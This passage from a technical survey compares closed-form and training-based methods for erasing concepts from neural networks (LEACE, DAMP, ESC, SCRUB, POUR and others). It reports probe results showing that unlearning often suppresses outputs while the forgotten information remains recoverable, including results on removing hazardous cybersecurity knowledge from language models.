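Soft weights have a disadvantage when the aim is to make a concept undetectable. If every weight is below 1, the edit is invertible, so a new linear classifier can undo it, as with CCUP. AI Engram at α = 1 deletes a direction completely only if no retained input uses it.

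### How each method chooses

| Method | What determines how much it removes |
|---|---|
| LEACE | The number of classes, minus one at most |
| Caption projection in CLIP | The number of forgotten captions |
| ESC | A percentage of the layer's width, usually tuned to between 1% and 3% |
| CASE | Enough directions to cover 95% of the target's squared length |
| Double Projections | One direction per target, with a chosen number of protected directions |
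| SPEED | One direction per target, with protection for the concepts that a trial edit moves most |
| CURE | Weights based on the target's singular values |
| AI Engram | Weights based on forgotten and retained data, with α from a grid search or from the size of the engram in each matrix |

The class count is the only one of these rules that guarantees linear guardedness, but it requires labels. A threshold such as CASE's 95% works without labels, but it measures the size of a direction rather than its relevance. In the earlier example of three forget images at (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1), the first direction accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the squared length. A 95% threshold would remove only that direction and leave the third image untouched. A small cluster within a forgotten class could survive in the same way.

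ESC can compute its edit without retained images, but tuning p requires some to check whether a given value harms the retained classes. An engineer who has none must use a value that worked on other networks, although the harm varies widely between data sets.

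## Which layers to edit

A network may represent the same concept in dozens of layers. Editing only the last layer leaves the concept readable in all the earlier ones, and if only an early layer is edited, later layers may rebuild the concept.

### Why one layer may not be enough

The last layer is the simplest to edit because no later layer can restore the concept. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) erased parts of speech from BERT's final embeddings and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Accuracy was high before erasure, at 94.1%, because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. It fell to 90.2% after they erased 12 broad tags and to 71.0% after they erased 45 finer ones. Removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. Most of the loss with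 broad tags came from function words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 percentage points, while accuracy on nouns did not fall.

After an edit removes a concept from an earlier layer, later layers can restore it in two ways. A nonlinear step can turn a difference in spread back into a difference in means, as the absolute value did for the cats and dogs. In a transformer, the network type behind BERT and most language models, attention also combines information from different tokens, so the concept can return from tokens that still carry it.

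*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) measured how quickly this happens in AION-1, a model that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies in 12 blocks. The concept was how widely a galaxy's light spreads across the sky. LEACE removed one direction from the output of the first block. The table gives the R² of new linear probes, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a constant guess. The last column gives results for a control eraser computed from randomly shuffled labels.

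| Point in the network | Unedited | LEACE | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 (edited) | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| After the attention step in block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| Final output | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 |

A single attention step restored the concept almost completely. The eraser removed linear information about the concept only from the average over a galaxy's tokens, so individual tokens could still encode it linearly. The experiment does not show whether the model recomputed the old representation or formed a new one.

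The edit did not keep the concept out of later layers, and it did lasting damage to other information. At the final output, a probe for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, had an R² of 0.865, compared with 0.918 in the unedited model and 0.908 with the control.

How much of a removed concept a network can rebuild depends on what information it still has. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, then trained new probes on the later layers. When the word itself was in the input, removing this information from one of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy by only 6 to 13 points. Removing it from a deeper layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points, perhaps because fewer layers remained to rebuild it.

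The early edits did more damage when a mask hid the word. After an edit to the second layer, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy. BERT could presumably recover the part of speech from a visible word, but had only the context when the word was hidden.

In image generators, by contrast, every cross-attention layer reads the prompt directly. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these layers, so editing one leaves the other 15 reading the original concept. Moon and colleagues therefore compute a separate CASE edit for each layer.

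### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing, the procedure from *LEACE*, erases a concept at every layer:

1. Collect the embeddings that enter the first layer and fit a LEACE eraser to them.
2. Apply the eraser.
3. Run the first layer on the cleaned embeddings. Its outputs are the inputs to the second layer.
4. Fit a new eraser to these inputs, apply it, run the second layer, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

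Each edit changes the embeddings in every later layer, so an eraser fitted to the unedited model may remove the wrong direction. Fitting all the erasers to embeddings from a single run of the unedited model would be simpler, but it carries this risk.

Suppose two cats enter the first layer at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two dogs at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so LEACE sets it to zero. The cats are now at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the dogs at (0, 3) and (0, −3). The layer then keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with its absolute value.

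In the unedited network, this layer sends both cats to (1, 1) and both dogs to (−1, 3). An eraser fitted to those outputs removes the direction (1, −1). In the edited network, the layer sends the cats to (0, 1) and the dogs to (0, 3). The same eraser moves them to (−½, 1½) and (½, 2½), which a linear classifier can still separate. An eraser fitted to the edited network's outputs removes the second coordinate instead and puts all four animals at (0, 2).

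Fitting erasers in sequence takes more storage or computation. The *LEACE* experiments stored up to 500 gigabytes of embeddings so that each layer had to run only once. Without stored embeddings, fitting each eraser means starting again from the input, so a 32-layer network requires 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 layer runs instead of 32.

Scrubbing still guarantees only linear erasure, so nonlinear steps inside a layer can use whatever remains.

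### What scrubbing did to language models

Editing every layer also compounds the damage. If each of 32 edits destroyed 2% of the remaining useful information and no later layer restored it, about 52% (0.98³²) would be left. According to *LEACE*, INLP removes so many directions that applying it to several layers makes a language model output gibberish.

The paper tested scrubbing on seven language models from Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia families. It erased part-of-speech information from the input to every block, using about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to test them, with labels from an automatic tagger. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The word-frequency baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency and ignores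 the context.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word-frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
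| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* concludes that language models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech. It attributes the higher losses with SAL to collateral damage, so testing with SAL alone would have overstated that reliance.

The Pythia results suggest that the LEACE figures also overstate how much damage comes from losing part-of-speech information. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than the word-frequency baseline. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use word frequencies, so it should do at least as well as the baseline. Some of the damage must have another cause, perhaps that the later layers received embeddings unlike any they had processed in training.

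The control with random directions doesn't rule this out. LLaMA 7B's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so about 17 random directions contain only 0.4% of their variance on average. The part-of-speech directions probably contain much more, in which case LEACE changed the embeddings far more than the control did.

Parts of speech are also a poor test of selective removal. They matter for predicting almost every word, so a large rise in loss could mean either that scrubbing worked or that it broke the model. *LEACE* itself calls for tests on much narrower concepts.

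### Tests on narrower concepts

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erased three narrower concepts from BERT: negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). It used LEACE to remove one direction from one layer at a time. As a control, it removed random directions, matching the size of the LEACE edit. The table shows how much closer together the edit moved the embeddings of sentence pairs that differ in the concept.

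| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| Sentiment | 2.6% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Entailment | 0.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |

The control changed these distances by less than 1%. The concept edits had their largest effects in the deeper layers, and they passed 8 of 11 checks of whether they affected only the intended concept. Their effects on distance were small, but erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on one test from 59% to 45.7%. Each edit covered only one layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether scrubbing a narrow concept from every layer would be equally selective.

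Editing more layers doesn't always work better. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) used INLP on different combinations of layers to make translation models translate idioms word for word. Edits to the lower layers generally succeeded most often, and including the sixth layer made success much less likely, though the results varied between languages.

An alternative is to test which parts of a network matter and edit only those. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) does this with LOCUS, a method for removing hazardous knowledge from language models. LOCUS pairs each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, copies a component's activations from one prompt's run into the other's, and measures how the model's preference for the correct answer changes. It tests whole layers first, then the blocks within the most important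 layers, and finally individual weight matrices.

In Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, the most important 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the total effect. LOCUS removes the part of the hazardous directions that overlaps with general abilities, then projects the remaining directions out of the selected matrices. It takes gradient steps afterward, so it isn't fully closed-form.

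Das and Roy varied how much of Qwen3-8B these edits could change. The model initially answered 62.1% of the hazardous questions correctly. With 0.1% of the parameters open to editing, accuracy fell to 53.7%. With 1%, it fell to 41.2%, and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. With 5%, accuracy fell only slightly further, to 38.8%, but general performance fell to 91.8%. Editing 1% of the parameters therefore produced most of the forgetting, and editing more mainly reduced general performance. SLUG, the method from Cai and colleagues, also limits its edit to a small part of the model, a single layer of CLIP.

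With trained methods, the results depend on both the layer being updated and the layer that supplies the training target. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) always updates the first block of an image generator's text encoder. Training that block to change the embeddings in one of the first three blocks erased concepts more strongly but substantially harmed retained ones. Targets in the last three blocks gave a better balance between erasure and retention.

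### How DAMP edits the whole network

Hatami and colleagues edit every part of an image classifier, but more gently in the early layers, which detect simple features that many classes share. They call their closed-form method DAMP (Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection). It divides a network into five stages and computes an edit for each:

1. Compute each class's prototype from the embeddings that enter the next layer.
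2. Find the weighted sum of the retained prototypes that is closest to the forgotten prototype, and subtract it. The remainder is the part of the forgotten class that the retained classes don't explain.
3. Scale the remainder to length 1 to get a direction q. For several forgotten classes, compute one remainder each and find perpendicular directions that span them all. These directions are the columns of Q.
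4. Replace the next layer's weights W with W(I − αQQᵀ), where α is the strength of the edit, and leave the bias unchanged.

As in Double Projections, the remainder is at right angles to everything the edit protects, so the retained prototypes are unaffected.

The earlier prototypes were (1, 1, 0, 0) for cats, (1, 0, 1, 0) for dogs and (1, 0, 0, 1) for ships. The closest combination to the cat prototype is a third of the dog prototype plus a third of the ship prototype, which is (⅔, 0, ⅓, ⅓). The remainder is (⅓, 1, −⅓, −⅓). At full strength, α = 1, the edit has the same effect on the next layer as moving the cat prototype to (⅔, 0, ⅓, ⅓) and leaving the other two in place. The cat prototype then points in the same direction as the average of the dog and ship prototypes but is only two thirds as long. The mean for cats therefore still differs from the mean for dogs and ships, so DAMP doesn't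 guarantee linear guardedness.

### How strongly DAMP edits each stage

To set the strength, Hatami and colleagues train a linear probe at each stage to tell forgotten images from retained ones. If its accuracy on held-out images is a, the strength at stage ℓ of L is

α = (2a − 1) × ℓ/L,

or zero if a is below 0.5. The first factor rises from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for a perfect probe, and the second rises with depth. For a probe accuracy of 0.9 at stage 3 of 5,

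α = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The edit then removes 48% of each embedding's component along q, which moves the cats to (0.84, 0.52, 0.16, 0.16). The same probe accuracy would give a strength of 0.16 at stage 1 and 0.8 at stage 5.

Hatami and colleagues tested the choice of strength by making two convolutional networks unlearn the frog class in CIFAR-10. The strength given by the formula reduced accuracy on frogs to zero. Weaker edits left substantial accuracy on frogs, and stronger ones did more harm to the retained classes. These results support an intermediate strength, but they don't separate the effect of the probe from that of depth.

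Hatami and colleagues say the formula has no adjustable parameters, but they sometimes raised the strengths by hand. For a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, they added 3.0 to every strength α. A strength of 0.48 would become 3.48, and the edit would multiply the component along q by 1 − 3.48 = −2.48, which reverses and amplifies the component instead of removing it. The classifier may stop predicting the class, but the next layer still receives the information that identifies the class.

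Even without this adjustment, α reaches 1 only at the last stage, and only if the probe is perfect. The layer after that stage is the classifier's head, so the strongest edit changes how the head uses the final embedding. Only the weaker edits to earlier layers change the embedding itself, so a new probe trained on it would bypass the edit to the head.

### One-shot statistics and class means

DAMP computes all its prototypes and strengths from the unedited network. Hatami and colleagues apply the edits from the deepest stage to the shallowest, but the order doesn't affect the result, because each edit changes a different weight matrix using statistics computed in advance. They decided against recomputing the prototypes after each edit because that would require repeated passes through the data and change the target directions during editing.

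Concept scrubbing accounts for that change. In the example with the absolute value, the direction computed from the unedited network was wrong once the first edit had changed the embeddings. DAMP could fail in the same way. It reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to zero in all its main tests, but Hatami and colleagues don't compare it with a version fitted in sequence.

DAMP also needs a direction outside the span of the retained prototypes. When it removes ten Tiny-ImageNet classes from a five-layer convolutional network, the other 190 prototypes almost certainly span all 128 dimensions of the final embedding. The remainder is then zero and DAMP skips the head, so all the forgetting must come from edits to earlier layers. This may help explain why accuracy on the retained classes fell from 54.8% to 34.7%. In ResNet-18, whose final embedding has 512 dimensions, it fell only from 53.3%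 to 52.1%.

Finally, DAMP assumes that classes are mostly linearly separable, and its reliance on class means can make it miss a class. Suppose the only retained prototype is (1, 0), and half the cats are at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1). The cats' mean is also (1, 0), so the remainder is zero and DAMP makes no edit. Hatami and colleagues suggest representing such a class by several directions instead of its mean alone. They expect the version that uses only the mean to work best in deeper layers, where the information about a class is often concentrated in a few directions.

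## Comparison with training-based unlearning

Training-based methods can change every layer of a model and don't require a concept to lie along a few directions. But their objective is usually defined on the model's outputs, so they can meet it without removing the concept from the embeddings.

### How the main trained methods work

SCRUB starts with two copies of the model, a fixed teacher and a student that it trains. For an image x, let d(x) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's class probabilities and the student's. It is zero when they agree and grows as they move apart. If the teacher gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and the student reverses these figures, then d = 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76. SCRUB trains the student to minimise

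α × (average d over the retain set) + γ × (average cross-entropy over the retain set) − (average d over the forget set).

Kurmanji and colleagues found that the loss oscillated when they trained on all three terms at once. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass through the forget set, which increases d, and a pass through the retain set, which lowers the first two terms. It finishes with extra passes through the retain set to restore any performance lost on that data.

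This makes the error on the forget set as high as possible, which can itself reveal that someone deleted those records. A version for privacy, SCRUB+R, saves a copy of the student after every pass. At the end, it measures the final student's error on new images of the same kind as the forget set, then goes back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. This assumes that a model that never saw the forget images should do about as well on them as on similar new ones.

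Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set at each step. Because this loss has no upper limit, training can ruin the model. When Lee and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer using only the forget set from Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 96.5% to 0.6%. The version that Hatami and colleagues tested also lowers the loss on retained images and gives the forget loss a tenth of the weight.

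Random relabelling gives each forget image the label of a randomly chosen retained class and trains the network on the new labels. SalUn (saliency unlearning) does the same but updates only the weights with the largest forget-loss gradients (the top half in Hatami and colleagues' tests). It computes these gradients once.

### Why training often changes only the head

These methods all calculate their losses from the model's final scores. Training can change the scores by altering the head or the layers below it, but the head affects them more directly. Lee and colleagues measured how far each layer's weights moved during unlearning and found that the change in the head dominated for every trained method they examined.

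*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that the model's accuracy on the forgotten class fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, but the accuracy of a linear probe hardly changed throughout training. Most of the training therefore took place after the model had stopped predicting the class, and the remaining steps still didn't remove the class from the embeddings.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that a model's outputs can match a retrained model's exactly while its embeddings still distinguish the forgotten images. If the retrained model's head multiplies each embedding by W, and v is a nonzero vector in the null space of W, then adding v to the embedding of every forgotten image leaves all scores unchanged, because Wv = 0. The forgotten images' embeddings have still shifted along v, and a linear probe can measure that shift. For a ten-class head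 on a layer 512 numbers wide, there are at least 502 independent choices of v.

### The Knowledge Retention score

Lee and colleagues test the embeddings directly with their Knowledge Retention score. They freeze the network below the head, train a new linear probe on its embeddings, and measure the probe's accuracy on forgotten and retained classes. They summarise the result as the harmonic mean of accuracy on retained classes and error on forgotten classes.

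ESC, which projects out the main directions of the forgotten classes' embeddings, was compared with nine other methods. The task was to make All-CNN, a small convolutional network, forget one class of CIFAR-10, or to make ResNet-18 forget ten classes of CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten classes' training images, except for the last column, which shows the probe's accuracy on test images of the retained classes.

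| Method | CIFAR-10, existing head | CIFAR-10, new probe | CIFAR-100, existing head | CIFAR-100, new probe | CIFAR-100, new probe, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.4% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| Retrained model | 0.0% | 41.3% | 0.0% | 54.7% | 73.1% |
| SCRUB | 10.4% | 80.4% | 19.2% | 74.9% | 65.6% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 86.8% | 0.8% | 86.7% | 71.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.5% | 93.2% | 13.2% | 52.4% | 62.2% |
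| Random relabelling | 13.3% | 98.1% | 27.5% | 46.5% | 61.5% |
| ESC | 9.5% | 8.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| ESC-T | 0.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 71.9% |

SalUn on CIFAR-10 is a clear case of output suppression. The edited model never assigned the forgotten class's training images to that class, but a newly trained probe classified 86.8% of them correctly. On CIFAR-100, gradient ascent and random relabelling left less recoverable information about the forgotten classes, but they also damaged the embeddings of the retained classes. ESC lowered the probe's accuracy on the retained classes by 4.8 percentage points, about as much as SCRUB did, but removed far more information about the forgotten classes.

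ESC did worse when the existing head made the predictions. On CIFAR-10, the model still labelled 9.5% of the forgotten training images and 10.7% of the forgotten test images correctly after ESC, while the SalUn and retrained models labelled none correctly. ESC moves the forgotten embeddings close to zero, which leaves the head with little information, so its accuracy is about what guessing among ten classes would give. An engineer could fix this by also blocking the forgotten class at the output.

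The probe figures probably underestimate how much information about the forgotten classes remains in the embeddings, because the probes again seem to have stopped training too early. On CIFAR-100, the original head recognised 96.7% of the forgotten classes' training images, but a new probe on the same embeddings recognised only 83.1%. Stopping early may improve ESC's results more than those of other methods, since a probe learns slowly from embeddings near zero.

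*Forgotten but Recognizable* reports a combined score of 52.8 for ESC after deleting a single class of CIFAR-100, which supports this suspicion. A score that low means the probe recognised more than half of the deleted class's images, unless accuracy on the retained classes had fallen below 56%.

### Should an edit go below the retrained model?

In Lee and colleagues' test, ESC retained less information about the forgotten classes than a model that had never trained on them. The Knowledge Retention score rises as less information remains, so ESC scored 94.4 on CIFAR-10 and the retrained model scored 72.9.

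Lee and colleagues defend this by arguing that a user who asks for something to be removed sees no difference if the model can still recognise it using what it learned from other data. The argument is strongest for a face or a dangerous capability, where the harm comes from what the model can do rather than how it learned to do it.

For deleting records, the retrained model is the better target. It learned everything it can recognise from the retained data, and removing that knowledge too can reduce accuracy. Doing so may also reveal which class was deleted to anyone who can read the embeddings, because a network that never saw a class would not normally give its images embeddings near zero. On CIFAR-10, ESC-T comes closest to the retrained model's 41.3%, at 12 points below. ESC is 33 points below and SCRUB is 39 points above.

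The retrained models are an imperfect reference because only the CIFAR-10 model was trained from scratch. Lee and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 and the vision transformer starting from weights that other researchers had trained on ImageNet or a larger version of it. Tiny-ImageNet takes its classes from ImageNet, so the retrained transformer had almost certainly seen the forgotten classes before. A probe recognised 66.6% of the training images from those classes.

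### A test that favours SCRUB

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, built a closed-form method and a trained one from the same projection. The closed-form version, POUR-P, takes the head's weight vector w for the forgotten class and multiplies every final embedding by

I − wwᵀ/‖w‖².

In a network trained for long enough, the class means tend to form the corners of a regular shape, such as a triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four. Projecting out the direction of one corner leaves the others as the corners of a regular shape with one fewer corner, so the retained classes stay as far apart as possible. POUR-D, the trained version, updates the layers below the head so that they produce the projected embeddings directly, using only forget images.

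On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, POUR-P reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 95.0% to zero, while accuracy on the retained classes went from 94.5% to 95.0%. With POUR-D, accuracy was 0.4% on the forgotten class and 92.9% on the retained classes. Gradient ascent and random relabelling, which also used only forget images, left accuracy on the forgotten class at 15.4% and 23.2% and lowered it to about 87% on the retained classes.

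Yong and colleagues then tested both versions with a linear probe, using the same type of network and the same data set, and compared the results with SCRUB and SSD (selective synaptic dampening). SSD uses a formula to shrink the weights that matter most to the forget set. The last column shows how closely the forgotten images' embeddings match those of retrained models, measured by centred kernel alignment. This measure compares the pattern of similarities between images in two networks and has a maximum of 1.

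| Method | Forgotten class, existing head | Forgotten class, new probe | Retained classes, new probe | Similarity to retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 0.580 |
| Retrained model | 0.0% | 45.1% | 98.3% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 46.0% | 98.1% | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0.0% | 70.2% | 97.4% | 0.603 |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 70.2% | 96.5% | 0.630 |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 83.4% | 98.1% | 0.627 |

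Here the trained method matched the retrained model almost exactly on the probe test, while the closed-form projection left most of the class recoverable. Lee and colleagues' results differ partly because SCRUB forgot incompletely in their experiments. The model's existing head still recognised 10% to 19% of the forgotten images, so they may have used weaker settings. Yong and colleagues report that SCRUB forgets less well on larger data sets and models.

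The geometry of the class means explains POUR-P's result. Suppose the means form a triangle, with cats at (1, 0), dogs at (−0.5, 0.87) and ships at (−0.5, −0.87). Projecting out the cats' direction leaves only the second coordinate, which is 0 for cats, 0.87 for dogs and −0.87 for ships. The cats' mean then equals the mean of the dogs and ships together, so a linear classifier that only separates cats from everything else can do no better than always giving the same answer.

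A probe for all three classes can still identify cats. It can assign a score of 2y to "dog", −2y to "ship" and 1 to "cat". At y = 0, "cat" scores highest, with 1 against 0 for the other two, and at y = 0.87, "dog" scores highest, with 1.74 against 1 for "cat". The LEACE edit that moved cats to the midpoint between dogs and ships has the same weakness. A test for a forgotten class should therefore include a probe that must also identify the retained classes.

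SCRUB closely matched retraining on the probe test but changed the embeddings differently. Its embeddings of the forgotten images were less similar to those of retrained models than the original model's were. SCRUB also shifted the mean embedding of the retained images in roughly the wrong direction. The cosine between this shift and the one that retraining causes was −0.28, compared with 0.54 for another retrained model.

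### What accuracy showed in the DAMP experiment

Hatami and colleagues compared their method DAMP, which edits every stage of a network, with seven other methods. They used three networks and four data sets (handwritten digits from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet), and made each network forget one class or several. One of the seven, logit masking, sets the forgotten classes' scores to minus infinity whenever the model runs. It changes no weights, so it removes nothing from the embeddings.

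The table shows accuracy on the retained classes for some of the 24 combinations. Every unlearning method listed reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to zero in these tests.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class: five-layer network | CIFAR-10, one class: ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, one class: vision transformer | Tiny-ImageNet, ten classes: five-layer network | Tiny-ImageNet, ten classes: ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
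| Original model | 89.6% | 84.8% | 73.9% | 54.8% | 53.3% |
| Retrained model | 90.7% | 86.0% | 76.9% | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 81.6% | 59.1% | 80.3% | 19.8% | 0.5% |
| Random relabelling | 90.4% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 53.2% | 51.3% |
| SalUn | 90.6% | 64.0% | 82.5% | 54.4% | 25.8% |
| Logit masking | 90.9% | 86.8% | 77.8% | 54.9% | 53.5% |
| DAMP | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.5% | 34.7% | 52.1% |

Logit masking did at least as well as the retrained model on the retained classes in 20 of the 24 combinations, and better than DAMP in 19. Masking can't lower accuracy on these classes, because it only blocks an answer that is wrong for every retained image, and this sometimes corrects a mistake. Since masking can get good accuracy scores without forgetting anything, such scores can reveal that a method is bad but can't show that it has removed the class.

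DAMP failed when the small network had to forget ten Tiny-ImageNet classes, and only gradient ascent did worse. Unlike the trained methods, DAMP needs a direction outside the span of the retained class means, and it probably could not find one in that network's narrow final embedding.

Trained methods also have an advantage on this measure that is unrelated to forgetting, because they train further on the retained images. On the vision transformer, ten extra passes through these images raised accuracy well above the original model's, even with gradient ascent. The results also depend on each method's settings. SalUn is random relabelling restricted to half the weights, but with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it scored 22 points lower than random relabelling. This suggests poor settings more than a flaw in the idea.

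### Selectivity and bias shift

To measure more than accuracy, Hatami and colleagues define a selectivity score for each layer. One linear probe separates forgotten from retained images, and another predicts the class of each retained image. Selectivity is the drop in the first probe's AUROC minus the drop in the second probe's accuracy, both in percentage points. If an edit lowers the first from 95 to 75 and the second from 90 to 85, its selectivity is 20 − 5 = 15. Logit masking scores zero because it doesn't change the embeddings.

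For forgetting cats and dogs in the five-layer network, the earlier methods had low or negative selectivity, while DAMP's was higher and closer to the retrained model's. The selectivity score weights a point of AUROC and a point of accuracy equally, which is an arbitrary choice. The score's first probe also separates only forgotten from retained images, so it could miss a class that lies in the middle of the others, as in the POUR-P example.

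Hatami and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the head's bias for the forgotten class. Several trained methods made it strongly negative, which suppresses the class without changing its embeddings. DAMP's shift is zero, but only because DAMP never edits biases. The retrained model's bias for the missing class is also strongly negative, since training never rewards the model for predicting that class. A large shift can therefore occur with real removal, and Hatami and colleagues agree that it proves nothing by itself.

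A further experiment deleted nine CIFAR-10 classes one after another. After the second deletion, random relabelling and SalUn gave zero accuracy on the newly forgotten class, but accuracy on the first had returned to about 90%, since the average over the two was about 45%. With DAMP, both stayed at zero. The comparison may be unfair, because we would expect this pattern if each round of training started again from the original model or treated the earlier forgotten classes as data to retain.

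### Data and running time

SCRUB and SalUn train on both the forget set and the retain set. DAMP also needs both, but uses them only to compute averages and train a small probe at each stage. ESC needs only unlabelled forget images, and POUR-P needs no images because it takes its direction from the head.

Lee and colleagues report running times for a different task, in which ResNet-18 had to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images. The table also shows the model's accuracy on those images afterwards, which should match the retrained model's.

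| Method | Data used for unlearning | Time | Accuracy on the forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Retain set | 2,682 seconds | 95.6% |
| SCRUB | Forget and retain sets | 160 seconds | 100.0% |
| SalUn | Forget and retain sets | 151 seconds | 100.0% |
| ESC-T | Forget set with labels | 29 seconds | 99.9% |
| Gradient ascent | Forget set | 27 seconds | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | Forget set | 2.6 seconds | 94.5% |
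| ESC | Forget set without labels | 2.2 seconds | 100.0% |

ESC was about 70 times as fast as SCRUB, but barely faster than random relabelling. When forgetting whole classes, it was 9 times as fast as the fastest earlier method in the comparison.

The last column shows that ESC's speed is of little use for this task. The model still recognised every image it was meant to forget, presumably because a random sample from all ten classes has no direction of its own to remove. Lee and colleagues rank ESC first here because they average its distance from the retrained model over four measures. Two of these are accuracy on retained images and on test images, where an edit that does almost nothing also scores well.

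### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning in language models

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison because it implements the same idea both with and without training. It aims to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, while keeping legitimate knowledge of the same field.

The method first passes 2,076 harmless requests through the model, each paired with a hazardous request on the same subject. At each edited layer, it finds the directions that account for 95% of the harmless inputs' squared length. Both versions then change only how the layer acts on the rest of the input, (I − P_B)h, where P_B is the projection onto those directions. The edit therefore doesn't affect the layer's output for an input that lies entirely within the protected directions.

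The trained version adds a small low-rank matrix to each edited layer and trains it by gradient ascent on 800 passages about hacking, with a cap on the loss to stop it from growing without limit. The closed-form version finds the main directions of those passages, with projection P_F, and replaces the layer's weights W with

W − W P_F(I − P_B).

This is the same formula that CASE uses for image generators, so it also leaves part of the target in place when the concepts overlap. If a hazardous direction has a cosine of 0.9 with a harmless one, 81% of its length remains after the edit. Hazardous and harmless requests share most of their vocabulary, so a closed-form edit that fully protects the harmless concepts may leave much of the hazardous ones in place.

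Ronchetti edited the attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers in four language models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, multiple-choice questions on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Guessing gives 25% on both. The last column shows how many of 519 hazardous requests the model answered instead of refusing.

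| Model | Version | Hazardous questions | General knowledge | Hazardous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Original | 49.3% | 73.9% | 22.5% |
| | Trained | 48.0% | 72.9% | 3.9% |
| | Closed form | 48.2% | 73.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Original | 41.1% | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| | Trained | 40.6% | 56.3% | 23.3% |
| | Closed form | 39.1% | 54.6% | 40.9% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | Original | 38.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% |
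| | Trained | 28.1% | 32.3% | 66.9% |
| | Closed form | 31.5% | 41.1% | 73.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Original | 42.7% | 58.0% | 98.8% |
| | Trained | 42.1% | 58.2% | 99.6% |
| | Closed form | 41.6% | 57.3% | 99.6% |

Neither version selectively removed hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell substantially only in Granite, where general knowledge fell even more. The trained version made three of the models refuse more often, especially Qwen, which still answered almost as many multiple-choice questions correctly as before. Ronchetti acknowledges that this is output suppression. The effect also seems to depend on the model already tending to refuse, because SmolLM almost never refused before or after training. The closed-form version barely changed how often Qwen refused, made Granite refuse slightly more often and made Gemma refuse less often.

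Ronchetti reports that the edited models kept at least 99.6% accuracy on harmless requests. This metric measures only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right. Granite scored 99.8% after training even though its general knowledge had fallen by 20 points.

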